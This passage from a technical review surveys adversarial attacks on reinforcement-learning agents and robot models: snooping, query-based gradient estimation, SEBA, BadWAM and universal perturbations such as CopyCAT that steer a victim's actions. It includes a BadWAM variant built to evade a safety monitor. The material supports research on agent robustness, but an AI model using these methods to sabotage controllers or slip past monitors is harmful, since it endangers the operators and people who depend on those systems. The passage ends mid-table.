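However, changing the action often had little effect. Even white-box attacks that changed about 99% of one agent's actions hardly raised its electricity use, because they mostly replaced one rate of charging with a slightly different one. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore add a layer to the network they use to compute the attack. For an agent with 20 discrete actions, the layer keeps only the highest score among the charging actions and the highest among the discharging ones, so the gradient pushes the agent from charging to discharging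 or the reverse. For an agent with a single continuous output y, the layer outputs y and −y.

Unlike the Atari experiment, the study also includes a white-box comparison. It measures electricity use relative to a building without the controller, so 1.00 means the controller saves nothing. With no attack, a PPO agent with discrete actions scored 0.88. At a budget of 0.05 on readings mostly scaled from 0 to 1, snooping raised this to about 0.91, and a white-box attack with the same extra layer raised it to 0.96. Snooping did about 38% of the white-box damage, though part of the gap may come from comparing a one-step attack with 100 steps of PGD. The snooping attacker needed a budget of about 0.13 to eliminate the savings. Agents with continuous actions lost their savings at a budget of only about 0.05 to 0.06.

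These budgets would make the attack hard to hide. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that perturbations above 0.03 were statistically detectable in this environment, and an eavesdropper attacking the discrete agent would need about four times that limit to cancel the controller's benefit.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a network to choose perturbations that minimise the reward of simulated robots, and this learned adversary outperformed snooping. Like snooping, it doesn't need the victim's weights, but it needs much more access because it has to run the victim repeatedly in the environment and collect its rewards. On the building controller, however, snooping with the extra layer made up for having only recordings by aiming for a harmful kind of action. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that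 it matched their learned adversary at a budget of 0.07, while the adversary could change most readings by 0.16 to 0.52.

The other two proxies have had less direct follow-up. Robust Sarsa, which Schott and colleagues list among the black-box extensions of gradient attacks, resembles the assessor in learning values from the victim's trajectories. But it learns a value for each state-action pair, so the attacker can identify harmful actions, which isn't possible with an assessor alone. On a robot with continuous actions, the attacker still needs the policy or an imitator to determine how a false observation would change the action. Andam and colleagues' Misalign attack resembles the psychic because it also relies on predicting observations without access to actions or rewards.

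## Attacks that query the victim

An attacker who can choose the victim's inputs, unlike an eavesdropper, can change a frame slightly and measure the response. The attacker therefore needs no surrogate, and the perturbation doesn't have to transfer, but attacking a single frame can take thousands of queries.

### Measuring the gradient pixel by pixel

Xiao and colleagues estimated the victim's gradient by finite differences. The attacker makes one pixel slightly brighter and records the victim's output, then makes the same pixel slightly darker and records the output again. The difference gives the gradient at that pixel:

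gᵢ ≈ ( L(s + h·eᵢ) − L(s − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here L is the loss the attacker wants to raise, s is the frame, h is the size of the nudge, and eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. After repeating this estimate for every pixel, the attacker can use FGSM as a white-box attacker would.

Measuring the gradient with two queries per pixel takes 2 × 84 × 84 = 14,112 queries for one 84 × 84 frame. An Atari agent's input contains four frames, so measuring the gradient for the whole input would take 56,448 queries.

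Atari games run at 60 frames a second, which leaves 0.017 seconds between frames. Timings by Tekgul and colleagues imply that a DQN playing Pong responds in about 0.0004 seconds. At that speed, 14,112 queries in a row take more than five seconds, or over 300 frames. Only about 40 fit between two frames, or about 170 between two decisions, since the agent acts on every fourth frame. Xiao and colleagues list the attack as too slow for real time, though they also test a faster version that reuses one estimated gradient on later frames. An attacker can pause a simulator but not a moving car, and in both cases the victim has to answer the test inputs without acting on them.

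The method also needs an output that changes gradually. For an Atari agent, this means action values or probabilities, because slightly changing one pixel almost never changes the chosen action. For a robot with continuous actions, the action itself can serve, because it is a list of real numbers that shifts slightly with the input. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which attacks robot models with a patch in the camera image, uses this in its black-box version. The attacker sees only the model's actions and measures how far they are from the target actions.

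### Testing the neighbours of sensitive pixels

Most of these queries achieve little if the victim ignores most of the screen. Xiao and colleagues therefore concentrate them on the regions where the victim is sensitive:

1. Choose k pixels at random and measure the gradient at each by finite differences.
2. Keep the pixels where the absolute gradient is at least a threshold θ.
3. Measure the gradient at the neighbours of those pixels, skipping any already measured.
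4. Return to step 2 with the new pixels, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The attack treats the gradient at every unmeasured pixel as zero.

The paper proves a condition under which this beats measuring pixels at random. Call a pixel sensitive if its absolute gradient is at least θ, and let P_random be the fraction of sensitive pixels in a random sample. Suppose the gradients of neighbouring pixels never differ by more than β. A pixel with an absolute gradient of at least θ + β then has only sensitive neighbours. For a pixel between θ and θ + β, let p₁ be the probability that a neighbour is not sensitive. Adaptive sampling finds sensitive pixels at a higher rate than random sampling if

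p₁ < 1 − P_random

To see why, suppose one round finds A pixels above θ + β and B pixels between θ and θ + β, and the attacker then tests one neighbour of each. The fraction of these neighbours that are sensitive is

1 − p₁ · B / (A + B)

which is at least 1 − p₁. If 10% of all pixels are sensitive, the condition holds whenever p₁ is below 90%. Sensitive pixels therefore don't have to form large, solid regions. They only have to be more common next to other sensitive pixels than elsewhere.

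The proof assumes that p₁ stays the same in every round and that the attacker never runs out of untested neighbours. In the experiments, neighbours do seem to run short, since the first ten rounds used about 123 queries each and rounds 41 to 100 used about 40 each. The paper's illustration of clustered gradients comes from an image classifier, not from one of the agents it attacks.

A second result limits the error of the estimate, provided the search has found every sensitive pixel:

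‖ĝ − g‖₁ ≤ S·C·h² + (d − S)·θ

The left side is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated gradient ĝ and the true gradient g. On the right, d is the number of pixels, S is the number of sensitive ones, h is the size of the nudge, and C is a constant that depends on the third derivative of the loss. The term S·C·h² bounds the finite-difference error at the sensitive pixels. The term (d − S)·θ bounds the error at the remaining pixels, where the estimate is zero but the true gradient can be as large as θ.

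FGSM tolerates much of this error because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If C·h² is smaller than θ, the estimate has the right sign at every sensitive pixel. To a first approximation, leaving the other pixels unchanged then reduces the attack's effect on the loss by at most ε(d − S)θ. Raising θ saves queries but also raises this bound.

On the driving simulator TORCS, full finite differences did more damage than FGSM from an independently trained surrogate, and adaptive sampling did about as much damage as the full method. The table shows the average number of queries per frame for adaptive sampling, compared with 14,112 for the full method.

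| Rounds | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,233 | 1,234 |
| 20 | 2,042 | 2,028 |
| 40 | 3,513 | 3,555 |
| 100 | 5,926 | 6,093 |

This saves between 57% and 91% of the queries. Even the fastest version would take about half a second per frame at the speed of the Pong agent, which is too slow to use on every frame. The TORCS agent was also easy to attack, since an ordinary transfer attack harmed it nearly as much as a white-box attack did. A rough gradient is enough against such an agent, but may not be enough against one that is harder to attack.

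### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also try random changes and keep those that help. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, SimBA, for image classifiers. The attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as a single pixel or a wave pattern across the image, and adds a small step in that direction. If the victim's confidence in its original answer falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, moves on to another direction.

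If the first try works half the time, each direction takes 1.5 queries on average, close to the 1.4 to 1.5 that Guo and colleagues measured. The directions are perpendicular, so later steps can't undo earlier ones, and T steps of length η produce a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most η√T. On ImageNet photographs, the median attack took 944 queries with single pixels and 582 with low-frequency waves.

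Perturbing one pixel at a time works poorly when each pixel can change only slightly. In the linear Pong policy from earlier sections, 400 queries would set about 270 pixels correctly. With ε = 0.01 and weights of size 0.01, this shifts the score by 270 × 0.0001 = 0.027, about 1% of the white-box shift. To do much damage with a few hundred queries, the attacker has to change many pixels at once and rely on the victim being sensitive to broad patterns, as classifiers often are. Guo and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a low-frequency wave lowered the classifier's confidence for 98% of the waves they sampled, compared with 73% of single pixels.

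*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that shift each colour channel up or down by the full ε. Each later step picks a square at a random position, shifts all its pixels by the same +ε or −ε in each channel, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. The squares shrink over time. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters each respond to a small patch of the image. Since the search never uses a gradient, it also works against defences that only make gradients uninformative.

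SimBA needs the victim's confidence in its preferred action, and Square Attack needs the scores of all possible actions because it tries to close the gap between the preferred action and the one with the next-highest score. Neither attack works as designed on an Atari agent that returns only its chosen action.

Newer search methods need even fewer queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) trains a reinforcement learning algorithm to choose the changes to the image. The attack fooled a classifier on CIFAR-10's small images with significantly fewer queries than Square Attack. It can also send queries for the same image in batches, which could help an attacker with little time between frames if the victim can answer several queries at once. The paper tested the attack on image classifiers, not on agents.

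### Moving the queries to a training phase

SEBA, which Huang, Jin and colleagues first posted in November 2025, makes all its queries before the attack begins. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns each clean frame into a perturbation, and afterwards needs only one pass through this network per frame. Three other networks help to train it:

- **The shadow critic** estimates the victim's discounted future reward while the attack continues.
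- **The discriminator** learns to distinguish altered frames from clean ones.
- **The world model** predicts the next frame and reward, which supplies simulated experience.

The shadow critic learns a value Q(s′, a) for each altered frame s′ and the action a that the victim takes on seeing it. Its target is

r + γ · Q(s′₊₁, a₊₁)

where r is the reward, s′₊₁ is the next altered frame, and a₊₁ is the victim's action in response to that frame. The generator then minimises the average of

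−log D(s′) + λ · Q(s′, a)

where D is the probability that the discriminator gives to the frame being clean, and λ, here 1, sets the balance between looking natural and doing harm. Because the critic and the generator depend on each other, training them together is unstable. SEBA therefore alternates between 5,000 steps for the critic and 5,000 for the generator and discriminator, 20 times over.

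The world model generates four simulated steps for every real one. The victim must choose an action at every step, real or simulated, so each real step leads to five queries. The 160,000 environment steps on the simulated robots therefore required 800,000 victim queries.

It is not obvious why the generator's loss works. A perturbation can do harm only by changing the victim's action, but the attacker can't compute a gradient through the victim, so each generator update treats the action a as fixed. The update therefore changes the frame to lower the critic's value estimate, without accounting for how the change affects the victim's action. One possible explanation is that the critic learns which kinds of perturbation tend to accompany failure. If a certain texture makes the victim act badly, it will probably appear in the following frames too, and the critic will learn to predict low rewards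 whenever it is present.

### Results on simulated robots

The victims were five simulated MuJoCo robots controlled from camera images and trained with DrQ-SAC, a version of SAC for images. Huang, Jin and colleagues compared SEBA with eight other attacks at the same budget of 8/255. Among the white-box attacks, the critic-based attack lowers the value the victim's critic gives to the frame, and MAD pushes the victim's action as far as possible from its original one. PA-AD combines reinforcement learning with the victim's gradients. The black-box attack OPTIMAL is the learned adversary of Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

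The table shows the victim's average reward and, in the last column, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical measure of how much the altered frames differ from clean ones. Lower values of both are better for the attacker.

| Attack | Access | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Reacher Hard | Hopper Stand | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 859 | 944 | 718 | 871 | 850 | – |
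| PGD | white-box | 151 | 343 | 118 | 232 | 1.9 | 109 |
| Carlini–Wagner | white-box | 183 | 439 | 134 | 332 | 8.2 | 111 |
| Critic-based | white-box | 118 | 231 | 117 | 214 | 8.5 | 115 |
| MAD | white-box | 29 | 150 | 39 | 26 | 1.3 | 106 |
| PA-AD | white-box | 147 | 324 | 186 | 45 | 25 | 98 |
| SimBA | black-box | 52 | 69 | 33 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 78 |
| Square Attack | black-box | 183 | 752 | 258 | 871 | 652 | 118 |
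| OPTIMAL | black-box | 272 | 631 | 326 | 593 | 332 | 93 |
| SEBA | black-box | 1.6 | 36 | 17 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 62 |

SEBA produced the lowest reward on every task, although its difference from MAD on Hopper Stand is negligible. The experiment has no random-noise baseline, but the Square Attack results partly make up for this. Square Attack changes almost every pixel by nearly the full budget, yet it had no effect on Reacher Hard. The size of SEBA's perturbations therefore can't explain why SEBA reduced the same agent's reward to almost zero.

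SimBA did far more damage than Square Attack on every task. It used 400 queries per step compared with Square Attack's 202, but this alone probably doesn't explain a reward of 2.7 under SimBA and 871 under Square Attack. Square Attack's loss and stopping rule both assume a fixed set of classes, which a robot with continuous actions doesn't have, so adapting the attacks to this setting may have weakened Square Attack more than SimBA.

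SEBA can also steer the victim. In a separate test, the attacker tried to keep one coordinate of the action, which can vary from −1 to 1, within a chosen interval of width 0.2. SEBA succeeded on 91% to 99% of steps, compared with 37% to 77% for PGD. The paper doesn't report how often the coordinate would have been in that interval without an attack, so it isn't clear how much of either method's success is due to the attack.

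### How a black-box attack can beat PGD

PGD uses the exact gradient, so it should be better than SEBA at changing the victim's current action. But like FGSM, it doesn't account for how much the new action lowers the reward. SEBA is designed to lower the reward over the rest of the episode, so it can make a small change to the current action that causes the robot to fall later.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent on a small grid. The agent earns +1 for reaching a target and −1 each time it enters a trap. It uses a table of the best move for every square instead of a neural network, so there are no network errors to exploit. An attacker who can shift the agent's apparent position by one square can still make it walk into a trap repeatedly. The attacker finds these shifts by learning which sequence of false positions gives the agent the lowest total reward.

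They found a similar effect on simulated robots. Under Robust Sarsa, a strong earlier attack, the robots stopped moving but still earned a small positive reward, less than a tenth of normal. The learned adversary made them run backwards, earning a large negative reward.

The SEBA results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Like PGD, SimBA targets the current action, and it doesn't have the gradient, but it beat PGD on four of the five tasks. MAD, another white-box attack on the current action, beat PGD on all five. PGD was therefore a weak white-box baseline in these tests, perhaps because of the loss it used or because it took only 20 steps. OPTIMAL has the same long-run aim as SEBA, but did less damage than PGD on every task.

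The difference between OPTIMAL and SEBA probably comes from how they search. A perturbation of a colour image has 3 × 84 × 84 = 21,168 values. OPTIMAL learns by trying perturbations and observing rewards, which give it little information about individual pixels. SEBA's critic is a network that the attacker owns, so the generator gets a gradient for all 21,168 values at once.

Huang, Jin and colleagues also removed parts of SEBA one at a time. In the "clean critic" version, the shadow critic learned from clean frames instead of altered ones.

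| Version | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Reacher Hard | Hopper Stand | FID | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SEBA | 1.6 | 36 | 17 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 62 | 160,000 |
| No discriminator | 3.2 | 23 | 22 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 97 | 160,000 |
| Clean critic | 19 | 118 | 60 | 13 | 11 | 61 | 160,000 |
| No world model | 0.2 | 36 | 28 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 64 | 800,000 |

The discriminator makes the altered frames look more like clean ones, and the world model replaces four-fifths of the environment steps, but neither has much effect on the damage. Training the critic on clean frames weakened the attack most, which fits the idea that the critic has to learn how perturbations relate to failures. Even this version beat PGD on four of the five tasks, so learning the rewards under attack improves SEBA but doesn't explain most of its lead over PGD.

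### Atari

PA-AD is a more demanding comparison because it combines a long-run objective with the victim's weights. In its original design, reinforcement learning decides how the victim's action probabilities should change, and the gradient then finds a perturbation that changes them in that way. On three Atari games, with Rainbow agents as victims, it did more damage than SEBA:

| Attack | Access | Freeway | Pong | Alien | FID |
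|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34 | 21 | 8,858 | – |
| Critic-based | white-box | 24 | 14 | 3,911 | 132 |
| MAD | white-box | 21 | 15 | 3,364 | 136 |
| PA-AD | white-box | 6 | −21 | 443 | 102 |
| OPTIMAL | black-box | 32 | 18 | 7,400 | 114 |
| SEBA | black-box | 10 | 3 | 982 | 82 |

The gap is largest on Pong, where the victim lost every point against PA-AD but still won narrowly against SEBA. Access to the weights seems to be an advantage when both attackers plan for long-run reward. PA-AD's weaker results on the robots are less informative because Huang, Jin and colleagues adapted it to use SEBA's generator architecture. They describe the adapted attack as a policy that chooses the whole perturbation, which would lose the benefit of searching over a few action probabilities instead of thousands of pixels.

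The other two white-box attacks look surprisingly weak on Pong. Tekgul and colleagues reduced a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 using white-box FGSM with ε = 0.01, about a third of the budget here. Rainbow agents may be more robust than DQN agents, but SEBA's lead over the critic-based attack and MAD doesn't show that it beats white-box attacks in general.

### What the queries cost

The table compares the resources needed to attack one victim. The figures for finite differences and adaptive sampling come from TORCS, and the others from the simulated robots.

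| Attack | What the attacker has to see | Environment steps in training | Queries in training | Queries per attacked step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | action values or probabilities | 0 | 0 | 14,112 |
| Adaptive sampling | action values or probabilities | 0 | 0 | 1,233–6,093 |
| SimBA | a graded output | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Square Attack | a graded output | 0 | 0 | 202 |
| OPTIMAL | rewards | 4 million | 4 million | 0 |
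| SEBA | actions and rewards | 160,000 | 800,000 | 0 |

Training SEBA takes 800,000 queries, as many as SimBA uses in 2,000 steps at 400 queries per step. SEBA therefore needs fewer queries overall only if the attacker perturbs more than 2,000 steps. A standard Atari agent, which makes 15 decisions a second, takes 2,000 steps in a little over two minutes. Against Square Attack, the break-even point is about 3,960 steps, but Square Attack did much less damage. On Atari, SEBA needed 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 queries, compared with 2 million of each for PA-AD and OPTIMAL.

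The break-even calculation leaves out two differences that may matter more than the total. SEBA also needs access to the environment and the victim's rewards during training, which SimBA doesn't. But SimBA has to finish its queries before the victim acts. At 0.0004 seconds each, 400 queries take 0.16 seconds, more than twice the 0.067 seconds between an Atari agent's decisions. An attacker who can't pause the victim may be unable to use SimBA, even for an attack that lasts only a few steps.

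### Two queries for the whole image

Simultaneous perturbation reduces the cost of a gradient estimate to two queries, whatever the size of the image. The attacker draws a random pattern u with +1 or −1 at every pixel, adds a small multiple of it to the frame, and then subtracts the same amount:

ĝ = ( L(s + h·u) − L(s − h·u) ) / 2h · u

On average over many patterns, ĝ equals the true gradient, apart from a small error due to curvature. A single estimate is mostly noise, however. For a linear score with weights wⱼ, the estimate at pixel i is

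ĝᵢ = wᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ·uⱼ·uᵢ

With 28,224 weights of equal size, the sum over the other pixels is typically 168 times as large as wᵢ. From two queries, the attacker therefore learns little more than whether to add or subtract this one pattern. Averaging over m patterns reduces the noise by a factor of √m, so it takes about 28,224 patterns, or 56,448 queries, to make the noise as small as the signal. Finite differences need the same number of queries for the whole input. The advantage of averaging over patterns is that the attacker can stop much earlier with a rough estimate.

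*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) used this method with very few queries. It attacked world-action models, which control robot arms and learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. These models are not trained by reinforcement learning. Each one plans a short sequence of actions, carries out part of it, then makes a new plan from a new image. Before each new plan, the attacker queries the model once with the clean image and 16 times with altered images, looking for a perturbation that changes the planned actions as much as possible. The perturbation budget was about 8/255.

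On the LIBERO benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks, this reduced one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. For the other two models, the paper also gives results for random noise and a white-box attack:

| Victim | No attack | Random noise | 17 queries per plan | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| IDM model | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

Random noise alone caused more than 70% of the query attack's drop in success. The search adds about nine percentage points to the drop, which is a real gain for 17 queries but much less than a reader would expect from the headline figures. The white-box attack is also not an upper limit, because it computes one perturbation at the start of an episode and reuses it, while the query attack finds a new one for every plan. On a second benchmark, RoboTwin, the query attack was weaker and left success rates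 of 75% to 86%.

Li and colleagues also tested a version that penalises changes to the model's predicted images, so that a safety monitor checking them would have less to detect. It did nearly as much damage, leaving success rates of 63.0% and 67.0% on LIBERO. With this version, increasing the number of altered images per plan from 1 to 32 reduced the joint model's success rate only from 67.8% to 60.3%, but raised the computing time per plan from 2.6 to 28.7 seconds. These times include extensive data logging, so an efficient attack would be faster, but a real robot would have to stand still while the attacker searched.

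As with SEBA, an attacker can avoid this delay by querying in advance. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses simultaneous perturbation to improve a visible pattern on a sphere in a simulated scene, switching between several robot models and tasks as it does so. The attack changes an object in the scene instead of adding a small perturbation to the robot's input, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of other query attacks.

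## One perturbation reused in every state

Even SEBA, which sends its queries in advance, has to run a network on every frame. A universal perturbation avoids this work because the attacker adds the same pattern to everything the victim sees. Most universal attacks need the victim's weights to compute the pattern beforehand, but they need no further information while the victim runs, not even the current frame.

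Schott and colleagues estimate that preparing a universal perturbation takes tens to thousands of forward and backward passes. They also consider universal perturbations less effective than ordinary ones, because one pattern can't fit every observation. The loss in effectiveness depends heavily on the victim.

### Building the pattern from one episode

Tekgul and colleagues adapted a method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had devised for image classifiers. The attacker copies the victim's network and then follows four steps:

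1. Watch the victim for one episode and save every state.
2. Keep only the critical states, where the choice of action matters most.
3. Go through these states in turn. If the current pattern doesn't change the victim's action, find the smallest extra change that does, add it to the pattern, and clip every entry to between −ε and ε.
4. Repeat step 3 until the pattern changes the action in 95% of the saved states or the attack reaches a limit on the number of passes.

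To find the critical states, the attacker applies a softmax to the copied network's action values and computes the variance of the resulting probabilities. The variance is high when the victim strongly prefers one action. The attacker keeps the states whose variance is at least the episode's average.

The smallest extra change comes from an existing method called DeepFool. Let g be the difference in value between the victim's preferred action and another action, and let w be the gradient of the other action's value minus the gradient of the preferred one's. DeepFool adds

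Δr = (g / ‖w‖₂²) · w

This step would exactly close the gap if the network were linear, because w · Δr = g. Real networks are nonlinear, so DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes.

Suppose the gap is 0.5 and w has entries of size 0.01 at all 28,224 inputs of the linear Pong policy. Then ‖w‖₂² is about 2.8, and the step changes each input by about 0.0018. FGSM with ε = 0.01 would change each input more than five times as much. This helps explain why the finished patterns are smaller than FGSM's perturbations at the same ε.

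An Atari agent sees four frames at once, so the pattern has four parts. UAP-S uses a different part for each frame. UAP-O uses the same part for all four, which the attacker finds by averaging the gradient over the frames.

UAP-O is weaker than UAP-S because it adds the same pattern to all four frames, while UAP-S can use a different pattern for each. If a linear policy gives one pixel the weights w₁ to w₄ in the four frames, UAP-S can shift the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + |w₄|), but UAP-O can shift it by only ε|w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄|. For example, a policy that detects motion might subtract the previous frame from the newest one, and adding the same pattern to both frames then has no effect. If the four weights have equal size and random signs, the largest shift UAP-O can produce is on average 37.5% of the largest shift UAP-S can produce.

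The third version, OSFW(U), is much simpler. It is FGSM with the gradient averaged over k saved states:

r = ε · sign( (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇J(sᵢ) )

OSFW(U) extends an attack by Xiao and colleagues, which Tekgul and colleagues call OSFW. OSFW averages the gradients over the first k states of an episode and perturbs the rest of that episode, so the attacker has to compute a new pattern for each episode, whereas OSFW(U) reuses one pattern in all later episodes. Averaging favours pixels whose gradient has the same sign in many states. Unlike the other two versions, OSFW(U) does not include a check that the pattern changes the victim's actions.

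### Frames the agent has already stored

Ordinary FGSM on stacked frames, like the snooping attacks, perturbs the same frame differently at each step. If an agent's input is frames 7 to 10 at one step and frames 8 to 11 at the next, frames 8, 9 and 10 need new perturbations at the second step. The agent has already stored those frames, so the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory.

Tekgul and colleagues consider that assumption too strong. They also point out that an attacker with this power doesn't need adversarial perturbations, because rewriting the memory is enough to ruin the agent's play.

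UAP-O avoids the problem because every frame carries the same pattern, whatever the frame's position in the stack. The attacker adds the pattern once, as the frame arrives, and the agent stores the altered frame. An attacker can instead compute a perturbation for the newest frame alone. In the linear model with weights of equal size, that frame provides only a quarter of the possible shift at each step, although earlier perturbations remain in the older frames.

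UAP-S is less suited to this than Tekgul and colleagues suggest. They describe a victim that builds each input from four new frames, so the attacker can add the four parts of the pattern in rotation. If the stack instead moves forward one frame at a time, as in the example above, each frame soon moves to an older position, where it needs a different part of the pattern from the one it arrived with. Only UAP-O works in that case without rewriting frames already in the stack.

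### Atari results and timing

The victims were DQN, PPO and A2C agents playing Pong, Breakout and Freeway, which gives nine combinations of game and algorithm. At ε = 0.004, UAP-S cut the return by more than half in all nine. At ε = 0.01, every attack reduced the victim's score to about the lowest possible, except against the PPO agent on Freeway. Random noise with the same budget caused no significant drop, so the size of the perturbation doesn't explain these results.

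The table gives returns for the two DQN victims at ε = 0.01, averaged over ten episodes, and the computing times for Pong.

| Attack | Pong | Freeway | Time to prepare | Time during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 | – | – |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 0.0 | none | 1.3 ms per step |
| OSFW | −20.0 | 2.0 | none | 5.3 s per episode |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per step |
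| UAP-S | −21.0 | 2.1 | 36 s | 0.027 ms per step |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 | 138 s | 0.027 ms per step |

UAP-O, the weakest of the universal attacks here, still did 97% of FGSM's damage on Pong and 88% on Freeway.

The attacker has 16.3 of the roughly 17 milliseconds between frames, because the DQN agent uses the rest to respond. Adding a prepared pattern takes 0.027 milliseconds. FGSM takes nearly 50 times as long but still fits easily into the interval, at least on the workstation used for these tests, so its main drawback here is the stored frames rather than its speed. Speed matters more for an attacker using a small device on the data link, or for slower methods such as OSFW, which has to pause the game or miss 102 states on average while it computes its pattern.

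The result at ε = 0.004, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image, probably overstates what an attacker could do to ordinary 8-bit images. Tekgul and colleagues added the patterns to frames that the victim had already shrunk and converted to greyscale, where pixel values can fall between 8-bit steps. DeepFool makes minimal changes, so rounding to 8 bits would erase the smallest entries in the pattern.

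Atari also suits a fixed pattern because its episodes look much alike. To test how much OSFW(U) depends on this, Tekgul and colleagues used it against an image classifier. It changed the classifier's output on at most 30% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 78% for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. An averaged gradient seems to work well only when the inputs are similar.

### Weaker results on simulated robots

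The attacks were less efficient against PPO agents controlling two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid. These agents receive measurements, so a universal perturbation adds a fixed error to each reading at every step, like a badly calibrated sensor. The agents don't have a separate value for each action, so the attack lowers the critic's estimate of the current state's value instead. As with the assessor in the snooping attacks, a lower estimate doesn't necessarily lead the agent to choose a worse action.

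The attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective, 20 times the Atari budget, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. FGSM was the strongest attack on Humanoid, but UAP-S did more damage than FGSM on Walker2d at budgets of 0.12 and above. Both attacks used the same poor objective, which was based on the critic. Tekgul and colleagues suggest copying the policy and maximising the change in its actions, but they did not test this.

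### Averaging gradients from queries

Tekgul and colleagues planned a black-box version that would first extract a copy of the victim and then rely on transfer. Xiao and colleagues had already tested replacing the exact gradients in OSFW with estimates from queries. The attacker estimates the gradient for some of the first k frames, averages the estimates, and adds the same perturbation to every later frame.

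On TORCS, this did nearly as much damage as the version with exact gradients, while random noise was ineffective. The attacker has to choose k, the number of frames to use. On TORCS, k = 10 seemed too few and k = 60 worked reasonably well. On Pong, k = 10 was enough for a strong attack, but on the driving game Enduro, k = 160 worked better than 10 or 60. An attacker who can't test the result wouldn't know which value to choose.

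Full finite differences take 14,112 queries per frame, or 846,720 for 60 frames. At the speed of the Pong agent from the previous section, that would take more than five minutes. Xiao and colleagues reduce the number of queries by using adaptive sampling on only the 20% of frames where the victim's action values vary most. With ten rounds of sampling, the 12 selected frames need about 14,800 queries, or six seconds. SimBA, at 400 queries per step, would use that many in 37 steps. However, more rounds of sampling, which require more queries, gave stronger attacks.

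The attacker still needs time to send these queries during the episode. To avoid this, the attacker could record frames in one episode, send the queries offline, and use the pattern in later episodes. The success of OSFW(U) suggests that this could work, but neither group tested it with estimated gradients.

Choosing frames with high variance seems to help. On TORCS, the 20% of frames with the most variable action values gave a stronger perturbation than the 20% with the least variable. Xiao and colleagues also present a proof, which is less convincing. In a corollary about attacking a single state, they claim that perturbing a state with higher variance lowers the expected return at least as much as perturbing one with lower variance.

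If the attack at step m switches the victim from action a to action â, and the victim acts normally afterwards, the loss is

γᵐ · ( Q(sₘ, a) − Q(sₘ, â) )

where Q is the value of an action in the true state. The corollary therefore requires a large difference between the two values when the variance is high. The proof obtains this by assuming that the state with higher variance also has a wider range of values, and that the loss from the attack is larger there too. Neither follows from the variance.

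For example, suppose the four actions in one state have values of 10, 10, 0 and 0, and those in another have values of 10, 6, 6 and 6. The variance is 33 in the first state and 4 in the second. The victim loses nothing if an attack switches it between the two best actions in the first state, but it loses 4 if an attack switches it from the best action to any other in the second. The corollary also doesn't describe how the attack uses these frames, because the attack computes the pattern from them and then perturbs later ones. High variance is best treated as a heuristic with some experimental support.

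### One mask for each action

A universal perturbation can also control the victim instead of merely disrupting it. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, prepare a separate pattern, or mask, for each action. The mask δₐ should make the victim take action a whatever is on the screen. The attacker chooses it to maximise the average of

ln π(a | oₜ + δₐ, earlier frames)

over 10,000 recorded observations, where π is the victim's policy and oₜ is the newest frame. The attacker keeps every entry within ε and can also penalise the mask's ℓ2 size to make it less noticeable.

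During a CopyCAT attack, a second policy chosen by the attacker selects an action based on the current observations, and the attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame. This stage requires no gradients or queries, but computing the masks beforehand requires the victim's weights.

CopyCAT changes only the newest frame, so the attacker never has to rewrite stored ones. This creates a small mismatch with training, because the older frames are clean in training but carry masks from earlier steps during an attack.

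To test for control, Hussenot and colleagues made DQN victims follow a Rainbow agent in games where Rainbow scores higher. A successful attack should therefore raise the victim's score, which a merely disruptive perturbation would be unlikely to do. Each result is an average over 80 runs for each of five victims.

In one setting, the victim took the intended action 85% of the time, but its score never reached that of the Rainbow agent. If errors were independent, a victim with that accuracy would complete a sequence of 20 intended actions only about 4% of the time. With larger budgets and little penalty on size, the victim did follow the other policy consistently. An attacker who only wants the victim to fail needs much less control, since a few wrong actions can lose a game.

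Hussenot and colleagues defend using the victim's weights by arguing that an attacker could compute the masks on a substitute network and transfer them. This is harder than an ordinary transfer attack on an Atari agent, because a transferred mask has to produce one particular action rather than any harmful mistake.

### Fixed patterns against a newer agent

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed pattern on DreamerV3, a world-model agent that combines each image with a memory of earlier ones. They computed the pattern from recorded frames by maximising the change in the victim's action probabilities. Their method is simpler than that of Tekgul and colleagues because it doesn't use DeepFool or select critical states, so they tested the general idea rather than reproducing the earlier attack.

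All attacks were white-box, with a budget of 24/255 (about 0.094). The table gives average returns over five episodes. The per-frame attacks are four earlier methods, including MAD and PA-AD, and CIVA is the researchers' own attack.

| Task | No attack | Fixed pattern | Four per-frame attacks | CIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
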